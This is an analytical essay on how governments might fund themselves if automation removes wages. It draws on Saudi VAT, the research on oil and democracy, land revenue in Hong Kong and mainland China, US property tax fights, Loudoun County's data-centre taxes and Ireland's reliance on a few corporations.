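In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes, but doubts that this will be the main difficulty. Most rich countries already have VAT, and a very rich economy could fund its government with fairly low tax rates. Weinzierl worries more about what people without jobs will live on. Instead of a universal basic income, he suggests paying people to do work they find meaningful, even if nobody would buy it today. He also thinks taxation helps people accept the political and economic system as legitimate, which could justify taxing the owners of capital even if that slowed growth somewhat.

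### Paying the tax out of a transfer

The equivalence result covers wages and wealth, but in an economy without work most people would have neither. They would pay the tax out of transfers, like the household on $30,000 described earlier, and the government could save more by cutting that household's transfer than it would lose in tax.

The example household spends its entire income of 40,000 a year and pays 20% of that in consumption tax. The table excludes other taxes.

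| Source of the 40,000 | State's balance with the household | If this income falls by a tenth, the state |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, or income from shares the household owns | +8,000 | loses 800 |
| Transfers | −32,000 | saves 3,200 |
| Half wages, half transfers | −12,000 | loses 400 if wages fall, saves 1,600 if it cuts transfers |

Every household in the table pays 8,000 in tax, but the government's incentive toward the second is the opposite of its incentive toward the first. The third household costs the state money overall, but the state still loses revenue if that household's wages fall. The government therefore keeps a financial interest in people who receive benefits, as long as they also have income of their own.

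The households that live on transfers can also make a tax base look broader than it is. Imagine an economy of ten families in which nobody earns wages. One family owns the machines, receives 1,000,000 a year in profits, spends 400,000 and reinvests the rest. The other nine live on transfers, which the government funds entirely from the 20% tax. If the transfers add up to *T*, then

*T* = 0.2 × (400,000 + *T*),

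which makes *T* 100,000, or about 11,100 for each of the nine families. They pay 20,000 of the 100,000 that the tax raises. If they all left the country, the government would lose that 20,000 and save 100,000. If the owners left and did their spending elsewhere, the tax would raise nothing, and the transfers would stop.

If the government cuts transfers and spends the savings on something else, such as its army, total spending need not fall. In a slump, though, the cuts could hurt the government itself, because shops would lose customers and their owners would have less to spend.

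The owners in this example pay only 8% of their profits in tax because they reinvest most of the money. They will owe tax on the reinvested money when they spend it, which could take generations. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems use most of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. A tax on human spending would then raise too little, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly.

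### What VAT supplies in Saudi Arabia

The price of oil fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016, and the six Gulf monarchies agreed to introduce VAT at 5%. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began charging it on 1 January 2018. Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15% on 1 July 2020, after the pandemic had pushed oil prices down again. Its citizens pay no income tax on their wages.

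The figures below come from the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Year-End Budget Performance Report* for 2024 and its *Quarterly Budget Performance Report* for the end of 2025. The quarterly report gives no separate figure for VAT.

| Billion riyals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1,259 | 1,112 |
| Oil revenue | 757 | 607 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 289 | 294 |
| VAT alone | 186 | – |
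| Pay of state employees | 562 | 575 |
| Social benefits | 101 | 99 |
| Deficit | 116 | 277 |

In 2024, VAT supplied 15% of government revenue and almost half of all tax revenue, while oil supplied 60% of government revenue. If VAT made up the same proportion of taxes on goods and services in 2025, its share of government revenue rose to about 17%, mainly because oil revenue fell by 150 billion riyals, four fifths of what VAT raises in a year.

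Non-oil revenue now covers 36% of Saudi state spending, up from 17% before the government launched its Vision 2030 reform programme in 2016, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple* (2026). It exceeded oil revenue in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time since 2020, according to the newspaper's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026). Saudi Arabia is thus becoming less of a rentier state in the ordinary sense, though oil still brought in over half of its revenue in 2025.

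The government pays some of the VAT back through a cash programme called the Citizen's Account, which compensates low- and middle-income families for VAT and higher energy prices and pays more to larger and poorer families. The cabinet approved the programme's rules on 12 December 2017, and the first payments arrived on 21 December, eleven days before VAT began, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Jadwa (2024), a Saudi investment firm, put the programme's cost at about 41.5 billion riyals, or 43% of spending on social benefits. The cost equals a little over a fifth of VAT revenue.

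Saudi VAT raises almost twice as much as all social benefits cost, so the state is not simply taxing back money it handed out. Citizens look much more like net recipients if we also count state salaries, which cost three times as much as VAT raises. Salaries are payment for work, not transfers, but Gulf governments have long used public jobs to share out oil money. When state employees spend their salaries, the VAT they pay comes out of money the state paid them.

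Many of the people who pay VAT are not citizens. Foreigners made up 42% of the population in the 2022 census, and tourists pay it too. Foreign workers or their employers also pay a levy on expatriates, which raised about 40 billion riyals in 2024. These workers cannot claim the Citizen's Account for themselves. Many of them contribute more than they receive in cash, as taxpayers do in the theory, but they can withhold the money only by leaving, and the state can deport them if they make demands.

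VAT has given the government a new reason to care about its citizens' prosperity. Before 2018, the state collected almost no extra tax when a Saudi found a job with a private company. Now it charges 15% VAT on the taxed goods that person buys, which comes to about 13% of what they spend on them. The number of Saudis in private jobs rose by 4.7% in 2024 to 2.4 million, according to the Ministry of Finance. The government was pressing companies to hire citizens well before VAT, so the tax can't explain that policy, but it does increase the revenue the policy brings in.

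### How Saudis reacted

Saudis complained online about the new prices. Within a week of the tax starting, King Salman ordered a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $267) for state employees and smaller payments for pensioners. The state also took over paying the VAT on citizens' private health care and schooling. In the same week, the authorities arrested eleven princes who, according to the public prosecutor, had gathered at a palace in Riyadh to protest against the state's decision to stop paying their electricity and water bills.

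The government was less generous in 2020. When the finance minister announced that VAT would rise to 15%, he also ended the 1,000-riyal allowance. For each employee, the state saved 1,000 riyals a month and lost at most the 130 riyals in VAT it would have collected when the allowance was spent. Shoppers hurried to buy cars, gold and household appliances before the increase took effect in July, and annual inflation jumped from 0.5% in June to 6.1% in July. No large protests followed, but the government bans demonstrations and has imprisoned people for what they wrote online, so we can't conclude that Saudis accepted the tax.

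In a television interview in April 2021, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government, called the increase painful and said it would last between one and five years. Tax receipts show no sign that the rate had been cut by the end of 2025, five and a half years after it went up.

The government used compensation again in October 2026, when the king ordered 500 riyals a month for state employees, pensioners and people on social security ahead of higher electricity and water charges from January 2027, according to Arab News' *King Salman orders measures to support citizens following Crown Prince’s proposal* (2026). Lower utility subsidies help pay for a 31% rise in the cost of government debt, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026).

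These payments suggest that the government worries about discontent, as Eibl and Hertog's explanation of Oman's welfare spending would predict. But citizens have no right to them. In November 2026 the king extended the Citizen's Account to the end of 2027 on the crown prince's recommendation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Orders One-Year Extension of Citizen Account Program* (2026). The tax has no end date, but families have to wait for another royal order to know whether the payments will continue after 2027.

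### Whether any say in government followed

Saudis have not gained a vote on taxes or spending. The king appoints all 150 members of the Consultative Council, which can advise on laws but cannot block them. A cabinet chaired by the crown prince approved the 2027 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*. Saudis last elected municipal councils in 2015. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries' political rights and civil liberties, gave Saudi Arabia 7 out of 100 in its 2018 report and 9 in its 2025 report.

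The Ministry of Finance now publishes more than it used to, including quarterly accounts and a simplified budget for citizens. This could help people criticise spending, as clear accounts did in Paler's experiment in Indonesia. But the ministry started the quarterly reports in 2017, before VAT, and they are at least as useful to lenders. The government borrowed to cover its entire 277 billion riyal deficit in 2025, and expects another deficit of 245 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Saudi Arabia's lenders have no parliament to protect them, as England's did after 1688, perhaps because they can look at the country's oil reserves and published accounts instead.

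Eight years is a short time for a political bargain to develop, and a government that still gets most of its money from oil may not need one. Saudis also had little chance to bargain, because a shopper can avoid VAT only by buying less, and a few people doing so makes no difference to the budget. Owners in Kananga, by contrast, could refuse to pay when the collector came to the door, and most did.

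Kuwaiti citizens used what political power they had to keep VAT out. Kuwait's elected parliament, the strongest in the Gulf, never passed the VAT that the six Gulf Cooperation Council states had agreed on. The emir suspended parliament in 2024 for up to four years. Kuwaiti voters had political influence without paying income tax or VAT, and while oil paid for their services, they had little reason to accept either tax.

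### Oil and democracy across countries

Eight years of evidence from one country is not enough to determine whether relying on taxes makes governments more democratic. Political scientists have compared many countries over longer periods, mostly to find out whether oil makes democracy less likely.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later than other countries with similar incomes and similar earlier levels of democracy. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and spend freely, it pays for police and soldiers, and it can bring in money without the changes in education and work that usually come with rising incomes.

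Ross examined taxes more closely in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004). People might demand a say in government because taxes take a large part of their income, or because they pay a lot compared with what the government spends on them. Ross found no support for the first idea, but countries did tend to become more democratic when taxes were high relative to government spending. This roughly means that people's net contribution matters, although Ross measured it for whole countries, not households. A low ratio of taxes to spending usually means that a government has oil, aid or loans to spend, so it is hard to tell whether taxes help democracy or other money harms it.

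Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole line of research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil states may differ from other countries for reasons that predate their oil. A badly governed country may also look dependent on oil because it has few other industries. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800 for some, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no general tendency of this kind, and in some tests democracy increased.

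Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long period as a whole hid an important change in who controlled the oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry. Saudi Arabia, for example, completed its purchase of Aramco in 1980. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had held back democracy since these takeovers, but not before them. If they are right, a rich industry does little political harm until the government can live on its revenue.

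Most of these studies measured oil production, exports or income, because figures for government revenue were full of gaps. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal used a new set of government accounts from the ICTD in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018). They found that countries whose governments relied more on non-tax revenue, especially from natural resources, tended to be less democratic. Their better data support Ross's side of the argument. But a government that relies less on oil must rely more on something else, usually tax, so these results cannot fully separate the benefits of taxation from the harm done by oil money.

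They also give little guidance about an economy in which people pay taxes from transfers. National accounts record VAT as tax revenue regardless of where shoppers got the money. The government in the ten-family example would appear to raise all its revenue from tax and none from windfalls, and its taxes would equal its spending. It would do well on Ross's 2004 measure, even though nine of the ten families made no net contribution.

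### VAT in democracies

The Nordic countries are the best evidence that a government can rely heavily on VAT and still answer to its people. Denmark introduced the tax in 1967, Sweden in 1969 and Norway in 1970, and all three now charge 25% on most goods. They are also among the most democratic and least corrupt countries. Shoppers pay VAT whether or not they notice it, so these countries count against the view that only visible, direct taxes keep governments honest.

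They also pay large transfers. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert found that countries with large welfare states tended to rely on broad taxes on consumption and work, and to tax capital more lightly than one might expect. Lindert thinks this helps explain why their economies have grown about as fast as those of countries with smaller governments. Poorer people pay a larger share of their income in VAT, but they get more back in services and benefits.

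The political scientist Junko Kato found a similar connection in *Regressive Taxation and the Welfare State* (2003). In Kato's account, countries that introduced VAT before growth slowed in the 1970s could use it to expand their welfare states, and voters came to associate it with the services it paid for. Governments that tried later usually needed the money to close a deficit, and voters resisted. Japan's ruling party failed twice before it introduced a 3% consumption tax in April 1989. That July it lost its upper house majority for the first time since it was founded in 1955, though a bribery scandal and anger among farmers also hurt it. Saudi Arabia, whose ministers do not face elections, raised its VAT rate in a single day by more than three times Japan's 3 percentage points.

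Parliaments in the Nordic countries controlled taxation long before VAT existed. Denmark's did so from 1849, and Danish women got the vote in 1915, half a century before Denmark introduced VAT. VAT therefore did not make these countries democratic, but they show that voters who can already remove a government do not lose control of it by agreeing to a large, partly hidden tax.

Nordic governments don't rely on VAT alone either. Denmark and Sweden get a little over a fifth of their tax revenue from it, close to the OECD average. More than half of Denmark's tax revenue comes from personal income tax, and each taxpayer receives a yearly statement of what they earned and paid. Chile is a harder case because it gets about 40% of its tax revenue from VAT and has been a democracy since 1990. But even in Chile, most people earn the money they spend by working.

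This distinguishes the Nordic and Chilean cases from an automated economy. About three quarters of working-age Danes have jobs, so most VAT in Denmark comes from households like the one in the table's first row or the mixed one in its third. If these workers lose their jobs, the government loses income tax and VAT and has to pay benefits. If machines replaced their work and the state replaced their wages with equal transfers, VAT receipts might not change. Danes could still vote out a government that cut the transfers. But the cut would improve the government's finances, whereas a fall in wages today damages them, so voters could not count on the finance ministry to oppose it.

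## Hong Kong and mainland China, where governments live on land

Governments could still tax land if wages disappeared, and the price of land depends partly on how much people want to live there. A government funded by land might therefore have a reason to make its towns pleasant, even for households that pay their taxes out of transfers. Hong Kong and China's local governments relied heavily on land revenue for decades, but they mostly sold land once instead of taxing it every year. Both have lost most of that revenue since 2021.

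### Why a land tax does so little damage

Land rent is what people pay to use a site, excluding any buildings on it. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George proposed that governments take this rent in tax and abolish their other taxes. He argued that owners do nothing to earn it, because an empty plot in a city centre gets its value from the shops, neighbours and public works around it. A land tax also does not reduce the supply of land, whereas a tax on wages may discourage work and a tax on buildings may discourage building.

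If investors want a yearly return of *i*, they will pay a price for a site of

*P* = (*R* − *T*) / *i*,

where *R* is the yearly rent and *T* is the yearly tax. With a rent of 10,000, a return of 5% and no tax, the price is 200,000. If the government takes 40% of the rent, the owner keeps 6,000 and the price falls to 120,000. The owner cannot pass the tax on to a tenant who already pays as much as the location is worth, and would lose more by leaving the site empty. The whole loss falls on whoever owns the land when the government announces the tax, because later buyers pay less for the site.

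Korinek and Lockwood think this old argument will matter more as wages shrink. Capital of all kinds now receives only about a third of output, so a government gains little by working out which part of that is land rent. It would gain much more if capital received nearly everything. They model an economy without labour in which output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*γ* × *F*^(1 − *γ*),

where *K* is capital that people can add to, such as machines, *F* is something in fixed supply, such as land, and *A* is productivity. A tax on the return to *K* discourages saving, while a tax on the return to *F* discourages nothing. If evasion limits how far the government can raise a consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would keep raising the tax on land until landowners no longer tended to need an extra dollar less than other people do. They would treat radio spectrum and satellite orbits the same way. But they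 warn that some things only look fixed, since higher prices for rare earths may lead companies to find more of them.

In this model, landowners receive a share 1 − *γ* of output, so the tax can raise no more than that. If the share were 10%, taking all of it would raise less than a third of what OECD governments now collect.

### How the two governments sold land

Hong Kong's government owns almost all the city's land and grants leases on it, usually for 50 years. The developer who bids the most pays an upfront sum called a land premium. Leases also restrict what people can build, so an owner who wants to replace a factory with flats pays a further premium. In 2017–18, auctions and tenders brought in HK$114.6 billion and lease changes another HK$49.3 billion, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *Major sources of government revenue* (2018). Land premium was the largest source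 of revenue that year, ahead of the tax on profits.

The other figures below come from the Secretariat's 2022 edition, Choy in the South China Morning Post, and the Hong Kong Government's *Budget Speech* for 2026–27.

| Financial year | Land premium, HK$ billion | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 60.9 | 13.5% |
| 2017–18 | 164.8 | 26.6% |
| 2020–21 | 88.7 | 16.3% |
| 2021–22 | 143 | 20.6% |
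| 2025–26 (revised estimate) | 17.5 | 2.5% |
| 2026–27 (estimate) | 18 | 2.4% |

On the mainland, the state owns urban land and villages own rural land collectively. A local government that wants to build on farmland takes it from the village, pays compensation, puts in roads and drains, and sells a developer the right to use it, for up to 70 years if the developer builds homes. In 2011 Landesa, a land rights organisation, surveyed 17 provinces and put the average compensation at about $17,850 an acre and the average price commercial developers paid local governments at $740,000 an acre.

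Local governments in mainland China came to depend on land sales after 1994, when a reform moved much of the country's tax revenue to the central government but left them to provide most public services. Revenue from land sales peaked at 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021, compared with 11.1 trillion from local taxes and fees. Local governments spent a large part of the land revenue on compensation and site preparation. But companies they had set up also borrowed heavily against land, so rising land prices funded more spending than the sales figures show.

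### What happened when developers stopped buying

The central government limited developers' borrowing in 2020, and several of the largest, including Evergrande, defaulted over the next two years. In the first ten months of 2026, local governments sold land-use rights for 1,853 billion yuan, 25.8% less than a year earlier, according to finance ministry figures in 千龙网's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026). That was 17 yuan for every 100 they raised from taxes and fees, compared with 78 in 2021. The full-year ratio will be higher because many sales take place in December.

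Governments cut construction more than social services. Spending from the budget that includes land sales fell by 13.8% and transport spending fell by 5.2%, while health spending rose by 7.8% and education spending by 1.4%. Even after these cuts, spending linked to land sales was 1.5 times what the sales raised.

There are some signs of recovery. In October 2026 the value of residential land sold in 300 cities was 89% higher than a year earlier, according to 财经网's *300城宅地出让金大增近9成！10月土地市场有何信号？* (2026). But buyers paid on average only 1.5% more than the reserve price, the smallest margin in years. Government revenue from land still fell that month (Cheng, 2026, *China’s Fiscal Revenue Returns to Growth, but Spending Remains Weak*), perhaps because developers often pay in instalments.

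A reform in August 2026 may reduce land sales further. For three decades, Chinese developers sold flats long before finishing them and used the buyers' money to fund their operations. When developers collapsed, many families had paid for homes that nobody completed, and the central government is now dismantling the system. This leaves developers with less cash for land. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that officials cancelled a September auction in Beijing for a site worth at least $1 billion because only one developer was ready to bid. The reform protects home buyers but costs local governments money. Their dependence on land sales gave them a reason to tolerate the old system, even though it exposed residents to large losses.

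Hong Kong has mostly replaced its land revenue with borrowing and money from public funds. Land premiums go into a fund for public works. In 2024–25, the fund took in HK$17.3 billion and spent HK$129.9 billion, according to the Legislative Council (2025). The government issued HK$130 billion of bonds to help cover the gap. In 2026–27, it plans to issue about HK$160 billion more and to transfer nearly HK$128 billion from other public funds, with the transfer making up a sixth of its expected revenue. The Brazilian towns that lost federal grants collected more tax from residents. Hong Kong had less need to do this because it had large reserves and could borrow easily.

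In February 2025 Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said the government no longer wanted to rely heavily on land sales, according to RTHK's *Govt won't rely on land sales for revenue* (2025). By October 2026 developers were bidding high prices again, and the government was planning to sell land more actively to raise money. Sing Tao Daily preferred this to borrowing in an editorial, because land sales incur no interest.

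### What selling land rewards

A government that is the only seller of land can sometimes earn more by selling less. Suppose the price of a plot, in billions, is 12 minus the number of plots sold that year. Selling six plots raises 36 billion, while selling ten raises only 20 billion, although ten would give residents more homes at lower prices.

Hong Kong's government has restricted supply in this way, but not only for revenue. In November 2002, after home prices had fallen by more than half in five years, it suspended its regular land auctions for over a year. Tens of thousands of homeowners owed more than their homes were worth and also wanted prices to recover. In the summer of 2026, the government offered just one residential plot for the quarter despite a rising market (Ye, 2026, *Hong Kong keeps tight grip on housing land supply despite property rebound*). Officials said railway and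 redevelopment projects would supply more homes later.

Hong Kong has no VAT and low income taxes, but its residents paid for part of their government through their rents and the price of their flats, which for many years were among the least affordable in the world relative to incomes. Unlike someone paying a tax bill, a tenant cannot see how much of the payment goes to the government, and so is in much the same position as the Ugandan shopper who paid VAT in the price of soap.

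Developers, by contrast, know exactly what they pay, and the government loses revenue within months if they stop bidding. Few companies can afford a plot that costs billions, so a handful supply much of this revenue. Hong Kong's real estate and construction industry also elects its own member of the legislature. The government therefore probably listens to developers more carefully than to tenants.

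On the mainland, land sales also encourage cities to expand. Once a neighbourhood is finished, there is no land left in it to sell, so a local government that needs money turns to farmland at the edge of the city. People who lose their land have often resisted. In 2011 villagers in Wukan, in Guangdong province, drove out local officials over land sales, and the province responded by letting them elect a new village committee. The influence they gained did not last, and in 2016 a court jailed the committee's elected leader for bribery.

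### Selling once or taxing every year

A government can sell the site in the earlier example for 200,000 or collect part of its 10,000 rent every year. If it later builds a railway station nearby that raises the rent to 12,000, a 40% tax on rent brings in another 800 a year, whereas a government that has sold the site collects none of the increase unless the owner asks to change the lease. The buyer might have paid more in advance for a promised station, but only if the promise was believable.

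A yearly tax also raises steadier revenue. Hong Kong charges "rates" of 5% of a property's estimated yearly rent. Between 2015–16 and 2017–18, land premiums rose from HK$60.9 billion to HK$164.8 billion, while rates brought in HK$21–23 billion each year. In mainland China, revenue from the yearly property tax rose 6.4% in the first ten months of 2026 while land sales collapsed. Businesses pay almost all of this tax because most homes are exempt.

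In *The Incentive Effects of Property Taxes on Local Governments* (1996), the economist Edward Glaeser argued that a property tax can make even a local government that cares only about revenue serve its residents. If people will pay more to live in a town with good schools and safe streets, providing them raises property values and therefore tax revenue. House prices also reflect what buyers expect in later years, so officials have some reason to start improvements that will outlast their time in office.

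Bates and Lien argue that owners of immobile wealth have little power over a ruler, but the people who make land valuable can leave a badly run town, and the tax base shrinks when they do. In Colombian towns, higher property tax revenue led to better services, as Glaeser would predict, although angry taxpayers could have produced the same result.

A property tax does not remove the temptation to keep housing scarce. Hong Kong can push up prices by withholding land because its residents cannot easily commute from elsewhere. A small suburb usually can't, because buyers can choose a neighboring one, but its homeowners may still oppose new building. In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel argued that because American homeowners have most of their wealth in their houses, they watch local government closely and support good schools, but also resist development that could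 lower prices.

### If machines outbid residents

Glaeser's argument holds only where residents' demand sets the price of land. Suppose families would pay 10,000 a year for a site, or 12,000 if the town improved its schools. With a 40% tax on rent, better schools would bring in another 800 a year. But if a factory run by machines offers 15,000 for the same site, the town collects 6,000 whether or not it improves its schools. It can collect more only by providing something the factory wants, such as a larger power connection.

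This is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. Machines do not need to be near a beach or a good school, so they can operate on cheap land that few people want. A town can also reserve land for housing, and families then still set the price of that land. But the town loses at least 1,200 a year in tax on each site it reserves, even with the better schools. The pressure to give up housing land would be greater in Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, when AI systems use most of the economy's output themselves.

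Where residents do set the price of land, a local property tax might keep a town's government dependent on them even if nobody had a job. If the national government paid every household a transfer and people could live where they liked, a town that attracted more households would gain their spending and their demand for land without paying for their transfers. The town would then have a financial reason to please them, even though they cost the national government money. Florida's retirement towns already benefit in this way from pensioners, whose federal pensions come from outside the state.

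The national government would not gain the same incentive, because when one town's schools draw families from another, land values rise in the first town and fall in the second. Total demand for housing would depend largely on how generous the transfers to households were. A national land tax would recover some of the transfer money that households spent on rent but, as with VAT, the government would still save money by cutting the transfers.

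### The tax that homeowners notice

People dislike property tax partly because they can see it. American homeowners often receive one or two large bills a year. *The Hated Property Tax* (2012), by Marika Cabral and Caroline Hoxby, compared these homeowners with others whose mortgage lender collects the tax monthly and pays it for them. Owners who paid through a lender had a less accurate idea of how much tax they owed. Areas where more people paid this way had higher property taxes and fewer tax revolts. Cabral and Hoxby relied on differences in payment methods that they considered unrelated to local attitudes to tax, which makes it more likely that the tax's visibility caused the resistance.

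The Kananga campaign suggested that a visible tax makes people question their government, and Cabral and Hoxby's results suggest that it also makes them try to get rid of the tax. Owners may have a good reason, because a rise in the value of a home gives them no cash to pay a higher bill. Automation could make this worse if industry bid up the price of land, because a household living on a fixed transfer would owe more tax on the same house and might have to sell it.

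Governments without competitive elections avoid the tax too. China began small trials of a yearly tax on homes in Shanghai and Chongqing in 2011. Its legislature approved wider trials in October 2021, but the finance ministry said the following March that conditions were not right to expand them that year.

In 1978 nearly two thirds of Californian voters approved Proposition 13, which limited property tax to 1% of a property's official value and let that value rise by no more than 2% a year until the owner sold. It protected people from sudden tax increases but weakened the incentive Glaeser described, because a city that improves its schools may now wait decades for most of the extra tax.

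Some recent campaigns have tried to abolish property tax. North Dakotans rejected abolition by a wide margin in 2024. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to end the tax on people's main homes, but the amendment Floridians approved in November 2026 only cuts it. It raises the exemption from non-school property taxes from $50,000 of a home's value to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028 (Commander, 2026, *Florida votes to slash property taxes as Amendment 3 passes*). Orange County expects to lose $275 million in revenue by 2028.

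The amendment needed 60% of the vote and received 62%. Florida Realtors, the estate agents' trade group, put $10 million into supporting it, according to *Florida approves Amendment 3 tax cut* (Goñi-Lessan, 2026). By the formula for land prices above, a lower yearly tax raises what buyers will pay, so current owners may gain from both lower tax bills and higher sale prices, while future buyers lose part of their tax savings to the higher purchase price.

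Fifteen of the roughly 30 state tax measures on ballots that day concerned property taxes, according to Kiplinger's *2026 Midterm Election Results Deliver a Split Verdict on Taxes* (2026). North Carolinians voted to make their legislature limit increases in local property taxes. Wyoming's voters rejected a property tax cut because they wanted to protect public services, according to Marketplace's *Wyoming and Florida voters come to different conclusions on property tax reform* (2026). A visible tax can therefore survive when people connect it with what it pays for. Ohio may vote on property tax in 2027, according to The Highland County Press' *Property tax relief on the ballot in seven states*.

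Florida's new exemption covers only people's main homes. Counties will therefore depend more on businesses, rented homes and holiday homes, many of whose owners vote elsewhere. Counties will still gain when an expensive main home rises in value. But a county that improves a neighbourhood will collect no extra tax from an exempt home there until the home's value passes $250,000.

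## Loudoun County and Ireland, which live on data centres and a few companies

Florida's counties will soon depend a little more on taxes from businesses, but Loudoun County, a Virginia suburb of Washington with about 455,000 people, already depends on them much more. It has the world's densest cluster of data centres, which supply almost 40% of its tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Ireland also relies heavily on businesses at the national level. A quarter of its tax revenue comes from taxes on company profits, and large American companies pay three quarters of that, according to the Irish Examiner's *Changes could leave Ireland 'even more reliant' on corporation tax*.

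By Drago and Laine's figures, Loudoun County already gets a larger share of its revenue from data centres than Norway gets from natural resources. Voters in Loudoun and Ireland can still remove the people who govern them, so the two places are a better guide to democracies with automated economies than most oil states are.

### How computers came to pay for Loudoun's schools

America Online, an early internet company, moved to Loudoun in the 1990s, and the area acquired a lot of fibre-optic cable. In 2000 a county official decided that zoning rules should treat data centres much like offices, according to *Data Center Growth and Energy Constraints*, a white paper by county supervisor Turner (2025). The county later courted developers and cut its approval process to six months, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*.

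Virginia's counties tax business equipment every year, as well as land and buildings. Loudoun charges $4.15 per $100 of value on computers and $0.805 on real estate, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. A company therefore owes $805,000 a year on a $100 million building and $4.15 million on $100 million of computers inside it.

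Residents have benefited from this. Over 13 years the county lowered its real estate tax by 48 cents per $100 and used data-centre money to build 32 schools, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The median home sold in February 2026 cost $760,000, and its owner would pay about $3,650 more a year at the old rate. Nearby counties and cities charge between $0.981 and $1.155 per $100, according to *Loudoun's Evolution*, a set of slides by the county's economic development director, Buddy Rizer (2026). Rising home values have offset part of the saving, and officials expected the average bill to rise by $141 in 2026.

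A government does not necessarily neglect its residents when others provide its revenue. Windfalls like Loudoun's did little to improve schools or clinics in Brazil's oil towns, but Loudoun began with rich, well-educated voters and a functioning county administration. Its homeowners still receive a property tax bill, which gives them a reason to follow the budget. The county also spent the data centre money on things residents could see.

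### A tax base that wears out

Land keeps its value and may gain more, but computers lose theirs within a few years, so Loudoun's revenue depends on companies continuing to buy new ones. Suppose a county values a computer at 50% of its price in the first year, 40% in the second and so on down to 10% in the fifth, then no longer taxes it. A company buys $100 million of computers every year, then stops buying them.

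| | Taxable value, $ million | Tax at $4.15 per $100, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| While it keeps buying | 150 | 6.2 |
| First year without purchases | 100 | 4.2 |
| Second year | 60 | 2.5 |
| Third year | 30 | 1.2 |

The county loses a third of the revenue in the first year, although the company has not moved any machines or broken any law, and may not intend to put pressure on anyone. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reports that Loudoun once overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly because of problems with the power grid. The following year it collected far more than it had forecast. An older county forecast, quoted by the industry group NetChoice, put revenue from computer equipment alone at roughly $1.37 billion by fiscal 2026, but in May 2026 Rizer expected about $1.2 billion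 from all data-centre taxes that year.

The county treats this as a risk in its budget for fiscal 2026. In 2023 its elected board of supervisors created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, meant to hold a tenth of the property taxes that data centres pay each year. The fund had $80 million, and the county administrator proposed adding $47.7 million to reach the target, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Loudoun now expects $1.3 billion a year from data centres (Sowers (2026), *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). With the addition, the fund would replace about five weeks of that revenue, which could cover a bad forecast but not the losses if the industry stopped investing.

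Dependence has kept growing anyway. Data centres supply 45% of local taxes in the fiscal 2027 budget and 69% of the increase in them, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis by a civic group, the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition. (The county's own figure of 38%, from the year before, is a share of all general fund revenue, which includes more than local taxes.) The group reports that the county has changed course and now plans to slow the growth of spending, give data centres no tax cuts, and use their surplus taxes for construction it would otherwise have borrowed for. The county also wants homeowners to supply more of the growth in revenue again, which means asking voters to give up part of an advantage they have had for a decade.

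### Ireland's largest taxpayers

Ireland's ten largest corporate taxpayers paid 59% of all corporation tax in 2024, up from 32% in 2008, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's independent budget watchdog. Three groups alone paid 46%, or about €13 billion. The council doesn't name them, but the Irish Examiner's *Ireland exposed as 46% of corporation tax comes from three firms* reports that they are understood to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly. If corporation tax is a quarter of all the tax Ireland collects, these three groups pay more than a tenth of that total.

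Very little of that depends on how well Irish people are doing. The companies sell mostly to the rest of the world, and much of their Irish profit comes from patents and software that their Irish subsidiaries own. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimates that the ten largest corporate taxpayers also paid €2.3 billion in payroll taxes in 2025, only about 4% of the national total. A recession in Ireland would barely reduce these companies' profits, but a change in American tax law or a competitor's better drug could cost the Irish government billions.

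The council has warned about this for years. In June 2026 its chairman, Seamus Coffey, compared the position with 2006, when the government relied on one sector, according to The Irish Times' *‘Clear echoes’ of Celtic Tiger in Government’s reliance on corporation tax* (2026). That sector was property, and when it crashed, tax revenue collapsed. In 2010 Ireland needed a rescue loan from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund.

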